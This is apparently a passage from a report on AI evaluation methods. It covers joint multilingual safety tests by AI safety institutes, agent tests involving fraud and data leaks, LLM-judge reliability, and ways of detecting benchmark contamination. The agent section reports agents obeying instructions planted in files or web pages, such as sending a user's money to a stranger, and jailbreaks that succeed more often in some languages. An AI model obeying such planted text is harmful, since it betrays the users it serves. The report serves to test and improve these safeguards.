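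On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest on intellectual property. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 for the other.

Much of the difference between languages came from the models. When a response was acceptable in English but not in another language, or the reverse, the teams attributed over 80% of cases to real differences in content. The Japanese team found that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model the figures were 33% and 23%, so the effect of switching language varied greatly between models. The Korean team counted 127 cases in which the response itself differed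 enough to change the result. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29. The paired test used earlier for models A and B gives a z of about 6, so an imbalance this large would be very unlikely by chance, although the count pools two models.

Even when responses differ in content, the translation can be the cause. In one Malay prompt, the English "forge" became a word meaning "copy", which sounds much more innocent. In another, the translation turned "Hello" into "Helo", and the model declined to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" isn't an English word. Canadian AISI graded the Cantonese responses by Canadian law and found that some prompts no longer described an offence. Copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems, for example, had expired in Canada.

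The models also often answered in the wrong language. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. Over 75% of one model's responses to Telugu prompts were in English. The Telugu scores describe what a Telugu speaker would receive, but they are weak evidence of how the model handles harmful text written in Telugu.

The set of prompts also differed between languages. The Canadian team translated 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, and left out the jailbreaks, which were the hardest category. Differences between the languages' overall scores therefore partly reflect differences in the prompts.

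Vij and colleagues describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2 27B, but the Mistral Large models with public weights have 123 billion, so a team trying to repeat the exercise would first have to ask which Mistral model Singapore used. The team would also have little information on random variation, because the results come from one run per language, after consistency checks in a few languages.

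The exercise also had a cyber strand, which the full report barely covers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes tests of Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on an internal French benchmark, with translations into Japanese and Korean. The teams agreed on the prompts in advance, and the UK ran everything in Inspect at a temperature of 1, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 100 messages. That meant 800 runs on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. The participants said the common set-up saved review time compared with the first exercise. They published no scores from this strand, so outsiders can't check whether the set-up also brought the results closer together.

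### Agents handling private data and money

The third exercise moved from testing chat to testing agents. Its first strand, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Agent A used a large closed model and agent B used a smaller open-weight one. Both agents used simulated tools, so nobody was harmed when a fraud succeeded.

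The tasks came in three kinds, and safe behaviour meant something different in each:

- In 93 tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
- In 38 tasks the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it resisted the instruction without refusing the user's own request.
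- In 25 tasks the request was harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a list of messages that included a password. The agent passed if it finished the job safely or asked for clarification.

Agent A passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46%. Agent B passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%. Agent A did better in every language, which suggests a real difference between the models. Both did much worse than the models in the chat exercise, but the models, tasks and pass rules had all changed, so the drop doesn't measure how much riskier agents are.

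Agents sometimes failed this test for reasons other than unsafe behaviour. In English, they failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they couldn't carry them out. Some of the tools contributed to these failures. For instance, a simulated GitHub search didn't accept the site's usual search terms. In the Telugu version, the translators had written people's names in Telugu script in both the tasks and the tools, but the agents sometimes changed them back to English letters, so the tools found no match.

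A higher pass rate could also reflect incompetence rather than safety. On tasks about sensitive information, agent B passed about 8 points more often in Farsi than in English. Canadian AISI concluded that the agent was worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, not more careful. It expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

Grading introduced further differences, even in English. Agent A's overall English pass rate is 57%, 59.5% or 60%, depending on the chapter of the report. Agent B's English result on the 25 vague or risky tasks is 12% in the Australian chapter and 28% in the Japanese one, a gap of about four tasks. Each agent had only one run per language in the main test, so new model outputs are unlikely to explain these differences. The graders, or their rules for excluding unclear cases, probably differed.

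Korea separately ran agent A five times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 and saw no significant change in the pass rate. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones from the same family, with one exception on fraud that the team could not explain. France tried a different model as the judge and gave it a simpler prompt. The judge no longer had to work out which kind of task it was grading, since the testers already knew.

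### Agents on cyber tasks

The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cyber strand on two open-weight models, E and F. They used the 40 tasks in Cybench and 79 easier ones in Intercode. In these tasks an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, for example by decrypting a file or exploiting a weakness in a program. The standard set-up used a temperature of 0.7 and allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams then changed one setting at a time.

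The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one comparison, model E solved 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench, and model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. A statistical analysis found no clear effect from adding reasoning instructions to the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools. This evidence is limited because there were only two alternative prompts, the margins of error were wide, and scores near zero on Cybench had little room to fall. When testers removed the Python tool, Python remained installed and the agents could still run it through the command line. They also used far more tokens, so the change did affect their behaviour.

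When the temperature was raised from 0.55 to 1.15, model E tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F hardly changed. Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their list of key findings, as their own analysis shows. The difference may come from the test settings rather than the models. Model F ran with top-p and top-k, two settings that stop a model from choosing very unlikely tokens. Model E ran without them, so a higher temperature could more easily lead it to poor choices.

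Doubling the token limit to 5 million brought almost no extra successes on Cybench, although Model E had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. Such failures are easy to misread as a sign that the model needed more tokens. The transcripts showed Model E repeating itself, with at least two consecutive pieces of reasoning nearly identical in 55% of its attempts. Model F was more likely to give up early. The models do seem to differ in persistence, but this had little effect on how much the extra tokens helped.

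Other failures came from the test environment. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of model E's. One task required a file from the internet that the agents couldn't reach, and both models failed it on all ten attempts. Another task's instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A more capable model might have worked around many of these faults, but the scores still probably understate what E and F could do.

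Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and model E was similarly inconsistent on 39. With only one attempt per task, the results on about half the benchmark would have depended on chance. Repeating the tasks reduced uncertainty in the overall score over the first five attempts, after which it levelled off.

### LLM judges against human graders

The second and third exercises measured how often LLM judges disagreed with people. In the table, the third exercise's entries give the figure for fraud, then the one for leakage, unless marked "overall". Judge C was a large closed model, and judge D was a smaller open-weight model whose developer lists English as the only supported language. A dash means the exercise didn't cover the language or its report gives no comparable figure.

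| Language | Second exercise | Third exercise, judge C | Third exercise, judge D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | 5% or less | – | – |
| English | 5% or less | 12%, 20% | 16%, 34% |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 22% overall | 27% overall |
| French | 8.3% | 10%, 20% | 14%, 34% |
| Hindi | – | 27%, 25% | 44%, 52% |
| Japanese | 18.9% | – | – |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | 30%, 45% | 38%, 45% |
| Korean | 6.7% | 9%, 25% | 16%, 28% |
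| Malay | 5% or less | – | – |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | 34%, 52% | 45%, 65% |
| Telugu | 15.0% | 35–40% overall | 35–40% overall |

These rates are less precise than they look. In the second exercise, the French team found 97% agreement on whether responses were acceptable and about 8% disagreement on refusals, so the 8.3% in the table seems to reflect mainly refusals. Cantonese was not tested on jailbreaks, which produced the most disagreement in every other language tested on them except English. In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues give overall ranges of 15 to 36% for judge C and 23 to 41% for judge D, but the Hindi and Mandarin chapters contain higher figures. The overall ranges exclude responses that people couldn't grade, while the Mandarin chapter attributes part of its disagreement to such responses.

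A judge can also have a low disagreement rate while missing many unacceptable responses. The Japanese team in the second exercise published a full breakdown for 400 responses from each model. For one model, people found 30 responses unacceptable, and the judge caught only 11 of them. Because it raised no false alarms, the judge disagreed with people about acceptability on just 19 of the 400 responses, or 4.75%. A judge that approved everything would have disagreed on 7.5%. Across both models, the judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable responses.

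The choice of grader therefore changed the scores. The judge rated 89.8% of the other model's Japanese responses as acceptable, while people accepted only 79.8%. The gap between the two models was 7.5 points in the judge's scores and about 13 in the human scores.

In the third exercise, errors in opposite directions sometimes cancelled out. The Japanese chapter gives pass rates for agent A in English according to people and to one of the judges. With the number of tasks of each kind, these rates convert into the following counts:

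| Kind of task | Tasks | Passes according to people | Passes according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request with planted instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Vague or risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

Both have an overall pass rate of 56%. An institute that checked only this total would conclude that the judge was perfect, even though it was far too lenient on harmful requests and far too strict on planted instructions. Institutes need to check judges separately for each kind of task, and response by response, because errors can also cancel out within one kind of task.

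In the second exercise, the judge's most common mistake was accepting responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In Farsi, it often missed refusals unless they came at the start. One French response refused to reveal a password but added that it was not "Delta012", which was the password, and the judge counted the password as protected. In the third exercise, judges sometimes passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while people counted the part already done against it.

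The human graders were not a perfect standard either. Four Korean graders disagreed in several cases, and some changed their minds on a second reading. For several languages, one person did all the grading. In the second exercise, graders in Japan could see the judge's verdict and the model's name, which may have pulled their labels towards the judge's and made disagreement look smaller. The third exercise moved the verdicts to a separate sheet, though graders could still consult them.

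### Planning the next exercise

The Network met in Seoul in July 2026 (UK AISI, 2026), but no fourth exercise appears to have started. The named models all date from 2024, and most comparisons between languages rest on a single run. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. None of the three exercises tested a contamination detector, even though they relied heavily on public benchmarks. The United States helped lead the first exercise and contributed to the second. The report on the third doesn't list it as a participant, although the cyber teams used US CAISI's version of Cybench.

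The exact scores are therefore little help in judging today's models. The mistakes are more useful, because a newer model can also run out of tokens or receive a bad translation. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't cover most of what the second and third exercises tested, so the checklist below draws on what went wrong in all three.

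Before the first full run, the participants should fix:

- The exact model version, host and sampling settings, including top-p and top-k.
- The prompts, token limits and rules for extracting answers. Every team should first score the same small batch of saved outputs, which would probably have exposed Singapore's answer-extraction problem on GSM8K before the full test.
- The same items for every language, or a common subset for comparisons.
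- Translation rules, including which names and terms must match between a task and its tools.
- What counts as a pass for each kind of task, which country's law applies, and how to count responses that nobody can grade.
- Proof that every task is solvable in the environment. A person or a scripted solution should complete each one.

They should then vary a few things on purpose, one at a time:

- The prompt style, temperature and token limit, starting with a handful of representative tasks.
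- The institute and host. A second team should rerun part of the test on its own systems.
- The attempt. Five per task is a reasonable start, given the cyber results, but a new benchmark may need more.
- The wording in each language. Native speakers could write some prompts from scratch, to show how much translation affects the score.
- The grader. At least two judges and two people should grade a shared sample, and the people should not see the judges' verdicts or the models' names.

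For every attempt, the log should contain:

- The full transcript, with the item number, settings and code version.
- The language of the response as well as that of the prompt.
- Why the attempt ended: a finished answer, a refusal, a token limit, an error or the agent giving up.
- Every failed tool call, and whether the fault lay with the agent or the environment.
- Each judge's verdict and reasons, and each person's first label, before any discussion changes it.
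- Any correction to a task, tool or scoring rule after testing began, with the scores before and after.

If time is short, institutes should start with the shared batch of saved outputs and the check that tasks are solvable. Both take little work compared with a full run, and they catch faults that repeating the test would not remove.

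## Testing whether a model was trained on the test questions

Two of the public benchmarks in the first joint exercise had already been found in developers' training data. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) report in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* that OpenAI found nearly all of SQuAD2.0 overlapped with GPT-3's training data. The developers of Qwen2.5-Coder found and removed text that overlapped with GSM8K. Contamination may therefore have raised Llama 3.1 405B's GSM8K score of about 96%, and the exercise gave readers no way to estimate by how much.

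Test questions can enter a model's training data at several stages. Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it on example answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) add in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* that users of a released model may paste test questions into it, and those conversations may end up in the next model's training data.

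Most detectors test for exposure, meaning that the training data included the questions or close variants. Exposure doesn't always raise a score, so an institute that finds it still has to work out whether it inflated the score.

### Searching the training data

A tester who has the training data can search it for the questions. The usual unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the simplest measure is:

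overlap(q) = n-grams of question q that occur in the training data / all n-grams of question q

A 30-word question contains 18 different runs of 13 words. If nine of them occur in the training data, the overlap is 50%.

Developers have used different rules for what counts as a match. According to Ravaut and colleagues, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Google flagged a question for its PaLM model if at least 70% of the question's 8-word runs appeared in the training data. For Llama 2, Meta counted the share of a question's tokens that fell inside a long matching run, allowing up to four mismatches. The same benchmark can be classed as clean under one rule and contaminated under another, so a report should include the rule along with the result.

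A match is close to proof that the text was in the training data, but the matching text may not include the answer. Reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD2.0 take their passages from Wikipedia, so a model may have been trained on the passage but not the question. Testers should therefore search for questions and answers separately.

Small edits defeat the method. Changing only the 13th and 18th words of that 30-word question removes all 18 matches, and translation or paraphrase removes them too. To find such copies, a tester can convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for training texts whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the question's:

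cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A language model or a person then reads the closest matches, because two texts on the same topic can be close without being equivalent.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for problems equivalent to benchmark questions. They searched all of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data and 1% of the pre-training data. They found equivalents for 76% of the CodeForces programming problems they checked and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They also ran the equivalent pairs through the filters that developers and researchers normally use, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

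The first two percentages depend heavily on the model that judged the matches. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-equivalent pairs, but the team checked up to 100 candidates per problem in each dataset. At a 5.5% error rate, 100 candidates would yield at least one false match for nearly every problem. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. The judge also missed some true matches, and the team did not search most of the pre-training data, so the real figures could be higher as well as lower.

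Some developers now combine the two searches. *IronLLM* (2026) describes searching the pre-training data for 5-word sequences, giving rare phrases more weight, and running an embedding search on the fine-tuning data. Outside institutes can seldom repeat these searches because they rarely have the training data.

### Canary strings

Benchmark developers can make contamination easier to detect by putting a canary string, a long random identifier, in every file. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic check, which is whether a model can reproduce the string. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to guess, so a model that reproduces it must have been trained on text containing it.

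With token probabilities, a tester can also detect a string that the model has only partly memorised. The tester generates m random decoys of the same format and ranks the real string among them by probability:

p = rank of the real string / (m + 1)

If the real string ranks first against 999 decoys, the p-value is 0.001, because a model that was not trained on the string has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking it first.

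A positive result shows that the model trained on some document containing the canary string. That document may have been the test file or a web page that quoted the string while discussing the benchmark. A negative result is only weak evidence that the model did not train on the test questions. People who copy questions into a forum rarely copy the canary, so a developer that filters out files containing the string may still train on those copies. The method also cannot be used for benchmarks released without a canary.

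### Likelihood tests

Pre-training raises the probability that a model gives to the text it trains on. A likelihood test measures how predictable a question's exact wording is to the model. The oldest measure is perplexity:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Here x is a text of N tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 means the model assigned every token a probability of 1.

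Perplexity averages over all the tokens, including many that any model could predict. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least likely ones, on the theory that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprising words. Their measure, Min-K% Prob, is:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E tokens in the lowest k%

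If a ten-token question has eight tokens with a probability of 0.5 and two with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, its perplexity is 4.1 and its Min-20% is −4.3. If training raises the two low probabilities to 0.2, the perplexity falls only to 2.4, while Min-20% rises to −1.6.

Shi and colleagues tested this on 394 Wikipedia articles that the models could have seen and 394 about later events. Setting k at 20 worked best, with an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random seen text as more suspicious than a random unseen one, and guessing gives 0.5. Even the better measure would misrank more than a quarter of such pairs. Results were worse for short texts and for texts that appeared rarely in a large training set, and both descriptions fit many benchmark questions.

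Min-K% also tends to flag unseen text made up of common words, as *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes. Its successor, Min-K%++, compares each token with the alternatives at the same position:

z(xᵢ) = (log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probabilities of all the tokens the model could have chosen at position i, weighted by each token's probability. The tester then averages the lowest k% of the token scores. The calculation needs probabilities for the model's whole vocabulary, which providers of closed models do not supply, so in practice the method is limited to open-weight models.

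A positive result on any of these measures means that a text is unusually predictable to the model, either because the model memorized it or because the text is simple. To tell which, a tester needs to set a threshold using similar questions that the model cannot have seen. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which seen and unseen texts had become hard to tell apart in modern models, and warns that small changes in wording can change the result.

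### The published order of the questions

In most benchmarks, the order of the questions is arbitrary. A model that wasn't trained on the benchmark file should assign similar probabilities to the published order and a shuffled one, but a model that was trained on it may have learned the published order and assign it a higher probability. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turns this difference into a statistical test.

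In the simple version, the tester joins the questions in their published order, records the log probability that the model gives to the whole text, and repeats this for m random shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. Going much lower takes an impractical amount of computing, so Oren and colleagues also split the benchmark into r blocks and shuffle within each one. For block i they calculate:

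sᵢ = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

A t-test then checks whether the mean of these differences, s̄, is above zero, using t = s̄ / (SD(s) / √r), where SD(s) is their standard deviation and r is the number of differences. A small positive difference in each of 50 blocks can add up to strong evidence.

An advantage of this method is that the tester sets the false positive rate in advance by choosing the significance threshold. But this rate holds only if the published order of the questions is random. If the questions were sorted by topic or difficulty, a model that was never trained on them may still assign a higher probability to that order because it reads more naturally. An institute writing a new benchmark can avoid this by shuffling the questions once before publishing them.

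To check how sensitive the test was, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The test detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. It will miss contamination if the model was trained on the questions individually, in another order or in paraphrase. The test found little evidence of contamination in four public models, but given these limits, that result is reassuring only about whole files that leaked into the training data repeatedly.

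Despite the paper's title, the method needs token probabilities and so counts as grey-box in the terms used here.

### Completing or guessing the text

With outputs alone, a tester can give the model the start of a question and see whether it continues with the exact wording. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, describe one scoring rule. The tester supplies the first 50 tokens, lets the model produce the next 50 at temperature zero, and counts how many match before the first error:

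score = matching tokens before the first error / 50

A model's long, exact continuation of unusual text is strong evidence that it saw the text in training. Code and other formulaic text can produce high scores even if the model never saw it, because there may be only one natural way to continue.

Guessing tests need only the model's answers. The tester can hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in, or show the original question with three paraphrases and ask which is the original. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on the second task. A model that picks the original for 40 of 100 questions is about 3.5 standard errors above that. But the model may pick the original because it reads better than the paraphrases, so the tester should run the same task on questions written after the model's training and compare the results.

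Both kinds of test miss a lot of contamination. Few texts appear often enough in pre-training for a model to recite them, and fine-tuning can make a chat model less likely to do so. If the model refuses or misinterprets the instruction, the result looks the same as if it had not been trained on the text. A positive result suggests that the training data included the wording of the question, but not necessarily the answer.

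### In-context tests

In-context tests add examples from a benchmark to a model's prompt and measure how its predictions change. The examples usually improve predictions if the benchmark is unfamiliar, but if the model trained on it, they may disrupt what it has memorised.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, call their version CoDeC. For each question x, the tester records the average log probability of its tokens, then puts another question from the same benchmark in front of it and measures again:

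Δ(x) = average log p(x with the example) − average log p(x alone)

The contamination score is the share of questions that became less predictable:

S = (1/N) × (number of questions with Δ(x) < 0)

If the example lowers the probability the model assigns to 170 of 200 questions, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat any score above 80% as a warning sign. Most benchmarks that a model had not seen scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, often because their questions were so varied that seeing one did not help the model with another. They therefore advise comparing several models on the same benchmark to look for outliers. About 100 questions are enough for a stable score.

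CoDeC responds to more than exact copies of test questions. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, its CoDeC score was high even on MMLU questions it had not seen. Fine-tuning on altered versions of the questions had a similar effect. This makes the test useful for detecting paraphrased and synthetic data, which text searches mostly miss. But a high score can't prove that the questions themselves were in the training data, because the model may have learned only their style.

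Lau and colleagues adapted the idea for testers who see only outputs. At selected points in a question, the tester has the model predict the next token, once with three similar texts from the benchmark in front and once without. The result is δ = 1 if the context corrected a wrong prediction, −1 if it spoiled a right one, and 0 if nothing changed. The contamination score is:

S = spoiled predictions / (spoiled + corrected predictions)

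In a patent text from one model's training data, the context made 11 correct predictions wrong and two wrong predictions right, a score of 85% (11 of 13). In a patent from 2025, it corrected ten predictions and made one wrong, a score of 9% (1 of 11). The context changes the prediction at only about a tenth of positions, so the method tests 16 positions per text where the question and the context share wording. Testing 100 texts takes at most 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 calls to the model.

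The method separated seen from unseen datasets well on older open models with known training data, but it failed on leading commercial ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly answered as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token only about 1% of the time. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models scored about the same on data they had probably seen as on data from 2026. Capable models predict most tokens correctly without the added context, which leaves fewer predictions for the context to change. The test also requires prefill, which lets the user write the start of the model's reply, and some providers have removed prefill from newer models.

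### Contamination during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Benchmark questions also leak into the later stages of training. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, which outsiders could check only because it was public. Olmo's developers had reported results on ZebraLogic and have since corrected the error.

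Fine-tuning on example answers still trains a model to reproduce text, so it leaves traces that likelihood and in-context tests are designed to detect. Zawalski and colleagues saw CoDeC scores rise above 90% after fine-tuning on a dataset. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a correct final answer, which does not directly make the text of the question or its published solution more probable. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train two models on half of the problems in several mathematics and logic sets. Perplexity, Min-K% and Min-K%++ identified those problems no better than guessing, with average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.53.

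Their alternative, Self-Critique, relies on a side effect of this kind of training: the model settles into one way of solving a problem that has earned it rewards. The tester has the model solve the problem, shows it that solution, and asks for a different one. For each token in both answers, the tester calculates the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about what to write next:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) × log p(v), summed over the possible tokens v

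The two answers give two lists of entropies, E₁ and E₂. The score is their similarity, reduced if one answer is much longer than the other:

score = cos(E₁, E₂) × (shorter length / longer length)

A high score means the model stayed on nearly the same path even though the tester asked it to change. Average AUCs for the two models were 0.70 and 0.64, which is better than guessing but too low to determine whether a model was trained on any single question. Two of the four test sets came from a competition with only 30 problems a year. A problem the model wasn't trained on could also score high if it has one obvious solution. The method needs token probabilities, but using the top three at each step worked nearly as well as using the top fifty.

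### Comparing public and held-out questions

All of these detectors look for traces of the text. A held-out comparison instead measures whether a model does better on questions it could have seen. Suppose that it answers 80% of 500 public questions correctly and 72% of 500 held-out ones. The two sets contain different questions, so the standard error of the gap is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.72 × 0.28/500) = 0.027

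The gap is 8 points with a standard error of 2.7, so the 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 2.7, or about 3 to 13. With only 100 questions in each set, the standard error grows to 6 points and the interval widens to about −4 to 20. This interval includes zero, so the same 8-point gap could easily be luck.

Even the larger test rules out only luck. If the held-out questions are harder, a model that has seen neither set could also score 80% and 72%. Test developers can largely prevent this by writing all the questions together and choosing the held-out ones at random. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the interval already covers. If other people write the held-out set later, it may differ in difficulty for reasons the interval doesn't cover.

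Older models can then serve as a control. A model that finished training before the benchmark came out can't have trained on the public questions, so any gap in its scores reflects difficulty or luck.

| | Public questions | Held-out questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| Older model, if difficulty explains the gap | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Older model, if the sets are equally hard | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

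In the last case, the new model's gap exceeds the old one's by 8 points, which suggests contamination. But the control also adds uncertainty. If the two models' errors were independent, the interval for the excess would run from about 0 to 16 points. A paired comparison of the two models would usually narrow this interval. Using several older models as controls is better than using one.

The control should also be reasonably capable. If the held-out questions are harder, and this alone lowers one model's score from 80% to 72%, the logistic formula given earlier for mixed models implies that a control scoring 10% on the public set would score about 7% on the held-out set. The control's 3-point drop would wrongly suggest that difficulty explains less than half of the first model's 8-point drop.

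Questions written after a model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data, can stand in for a held-out set. Ravaut and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on programming problems that were more common on GitHub, but only for problems from before the cutoff. They also cite work in which scores did not drop on newer data, though newer problems can be easier.

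A model trained on test questions may also show no gap between its scores on those questions and on held-out ones. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not seen, while its score on a related benchmark stayed flat. Comparing the two halves would not have revealed the training. On MBPP, training on reworded problems raised scores by 2 points on the problems the team had reworded and by 7 on the rest, so the gap could even be the reverse of what contamination would be expected to produce.

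Even when only 4 in every 10,000 training items were reworded MuSR questions, scores on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. This shows how much such data could inflate a score, but not that it did so in Olmo 3, because the team had found no equivalents of MuSR in the part of the model's real training data that it searched. Part of the gain may also have come from learning an unfamiliar format.

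Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that holding questions back stops only one of the routes by which training can give a model the answers. Three others remain open:

- The training data may contain the sources of the questions. A private test on genetics built from published case reports is an example.
- The model may have learned the outcome of an event that a question asks it to predict.
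- The questions may be new but follow a template that the model has practised many times.

For the third, they suggest choosing changes in advance, such as new names and numbers, and reporting the scores on both the original and altered questions.

### Proof of exposure and proof of inflation

A canary string or an order test can show that a benchmark was in a model's training data, but not that the model's score rose as a result. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured both exposure and its effect on scores by training small models on data that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. A single copy made the published solutions much more predictable to almost all the models. With up to ten copies, however, the models solved hardly more problems than models trained on none, and scores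 did not jump to the maximum until around 100 copies. Between one and ten copies, a likelihood test could therefore correctly detect exposure while the score remained a fair measure of ability.

The models in that study had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems they hadn't seen in training, so the thresholds may not carry over to large models. Cheng and colleagues report that contamination affects larger models more strongly. They also report that the gain from seeing test questions early in training fades as training continues, and that late exposure leaves a larger gain. Questions that leak into fine-tuning data are therefore probably a greater concern than a copy in a web crawl.

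To prove that exposure to test answers inflated a model's score, one would need to know what the same model would have scored without it. Singh (2026) measured this in *LeakScale* by writing 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and making the correct answer impossible to work out from the task. For each of two base models, Singh trained one version on the answers to half the tasks and another on the answers to the rest, so each task was attempted by a version that had seen its answer and one that hadn't. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level of guessing. The experiment shows that exposure caused the gain, but the result can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks, because the gain varied threefold between models and types of task, and because a capable model can work out many of the answers on an ordinary benchmark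 anyway.

The two experiments gave different results for reworded questions. In Schaeffer and colleagues' models, the gain vanished when the problems had new wording or new numbers. In Singh's models, it stayed almost the same after a paraphrase and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after a change to the structure of the task. This is probably because Schaeffer's models had memorised long solutions word for word, while Singh's had learned short facts that applied however the task was phrased. An institute can therefore treat a clear drop on reworded questions as evidence of inflation, provided that older models show no such drop. A model that shows no drop may still have an inflated score.

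Translation makes contamination harder to detect for institutes that run joint tests. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which training on translated benchmarks raised scores on the English originals, and existing detectors missed it. A search for the English text would not reveal that a developer had trained on a Korean version, for example.

Developers have compared their models' scores on test questions that overlap with the training data and on questions that don't, with mixed results. OpenAI found little difference for GPT-3 and GPT-4, as did Google for PaLM, but Meta concluded that contamination had raised Llama 3's scores on two common benchmarks. These comparisons are weaker evidence than Singh's because the leaked questions may also be easier.

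A report should state whether its evidence concerns exposure, such as the model reproducing the canary string, or the score, such as the model scoring 8 points higher on public questions than on held-out ones chosen at random. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording what the tester looked for, the access available, the data used to calibrate the detector, the analysis of false positives, and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. No single method covers every type of contamination, and *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports only 201 successes in 335 detection trials, mostly on fine-tuned models.

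### What an institute can use

An institute can run every grey-box test on an open-weight model, because it can run the model on its own computers and see all the token probabilities. For a closed model, it should check what the provider's interface returns. Likelihood tests, order tests and CoDeC need probabilities for text that the tester supplies, but some interfaces return them only for text that the model writes.

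An institute with black-box access should usually start by comparing models' scores on the public test and on held-out questions, including older models, because this gives a direct estimate of how much contamination raised the score. Adding reworded questions and completion tests takes little extra work.

| Detector | Least access needed | Usable with black-box access only? | What a positive result supports |
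|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram search | White-box, with training data | No | The text is in the training data |
| Embedding search | White-box, with training data | No | Equivalent questions are in the training data |
| Canary string | Black-box; token probabilities make it more sensitive | Yes, if the benchmark has a canary | The model trained on a document with the string |
| Perplexity and Min-K% | Grey-box | No | The wording is unusually predictable |
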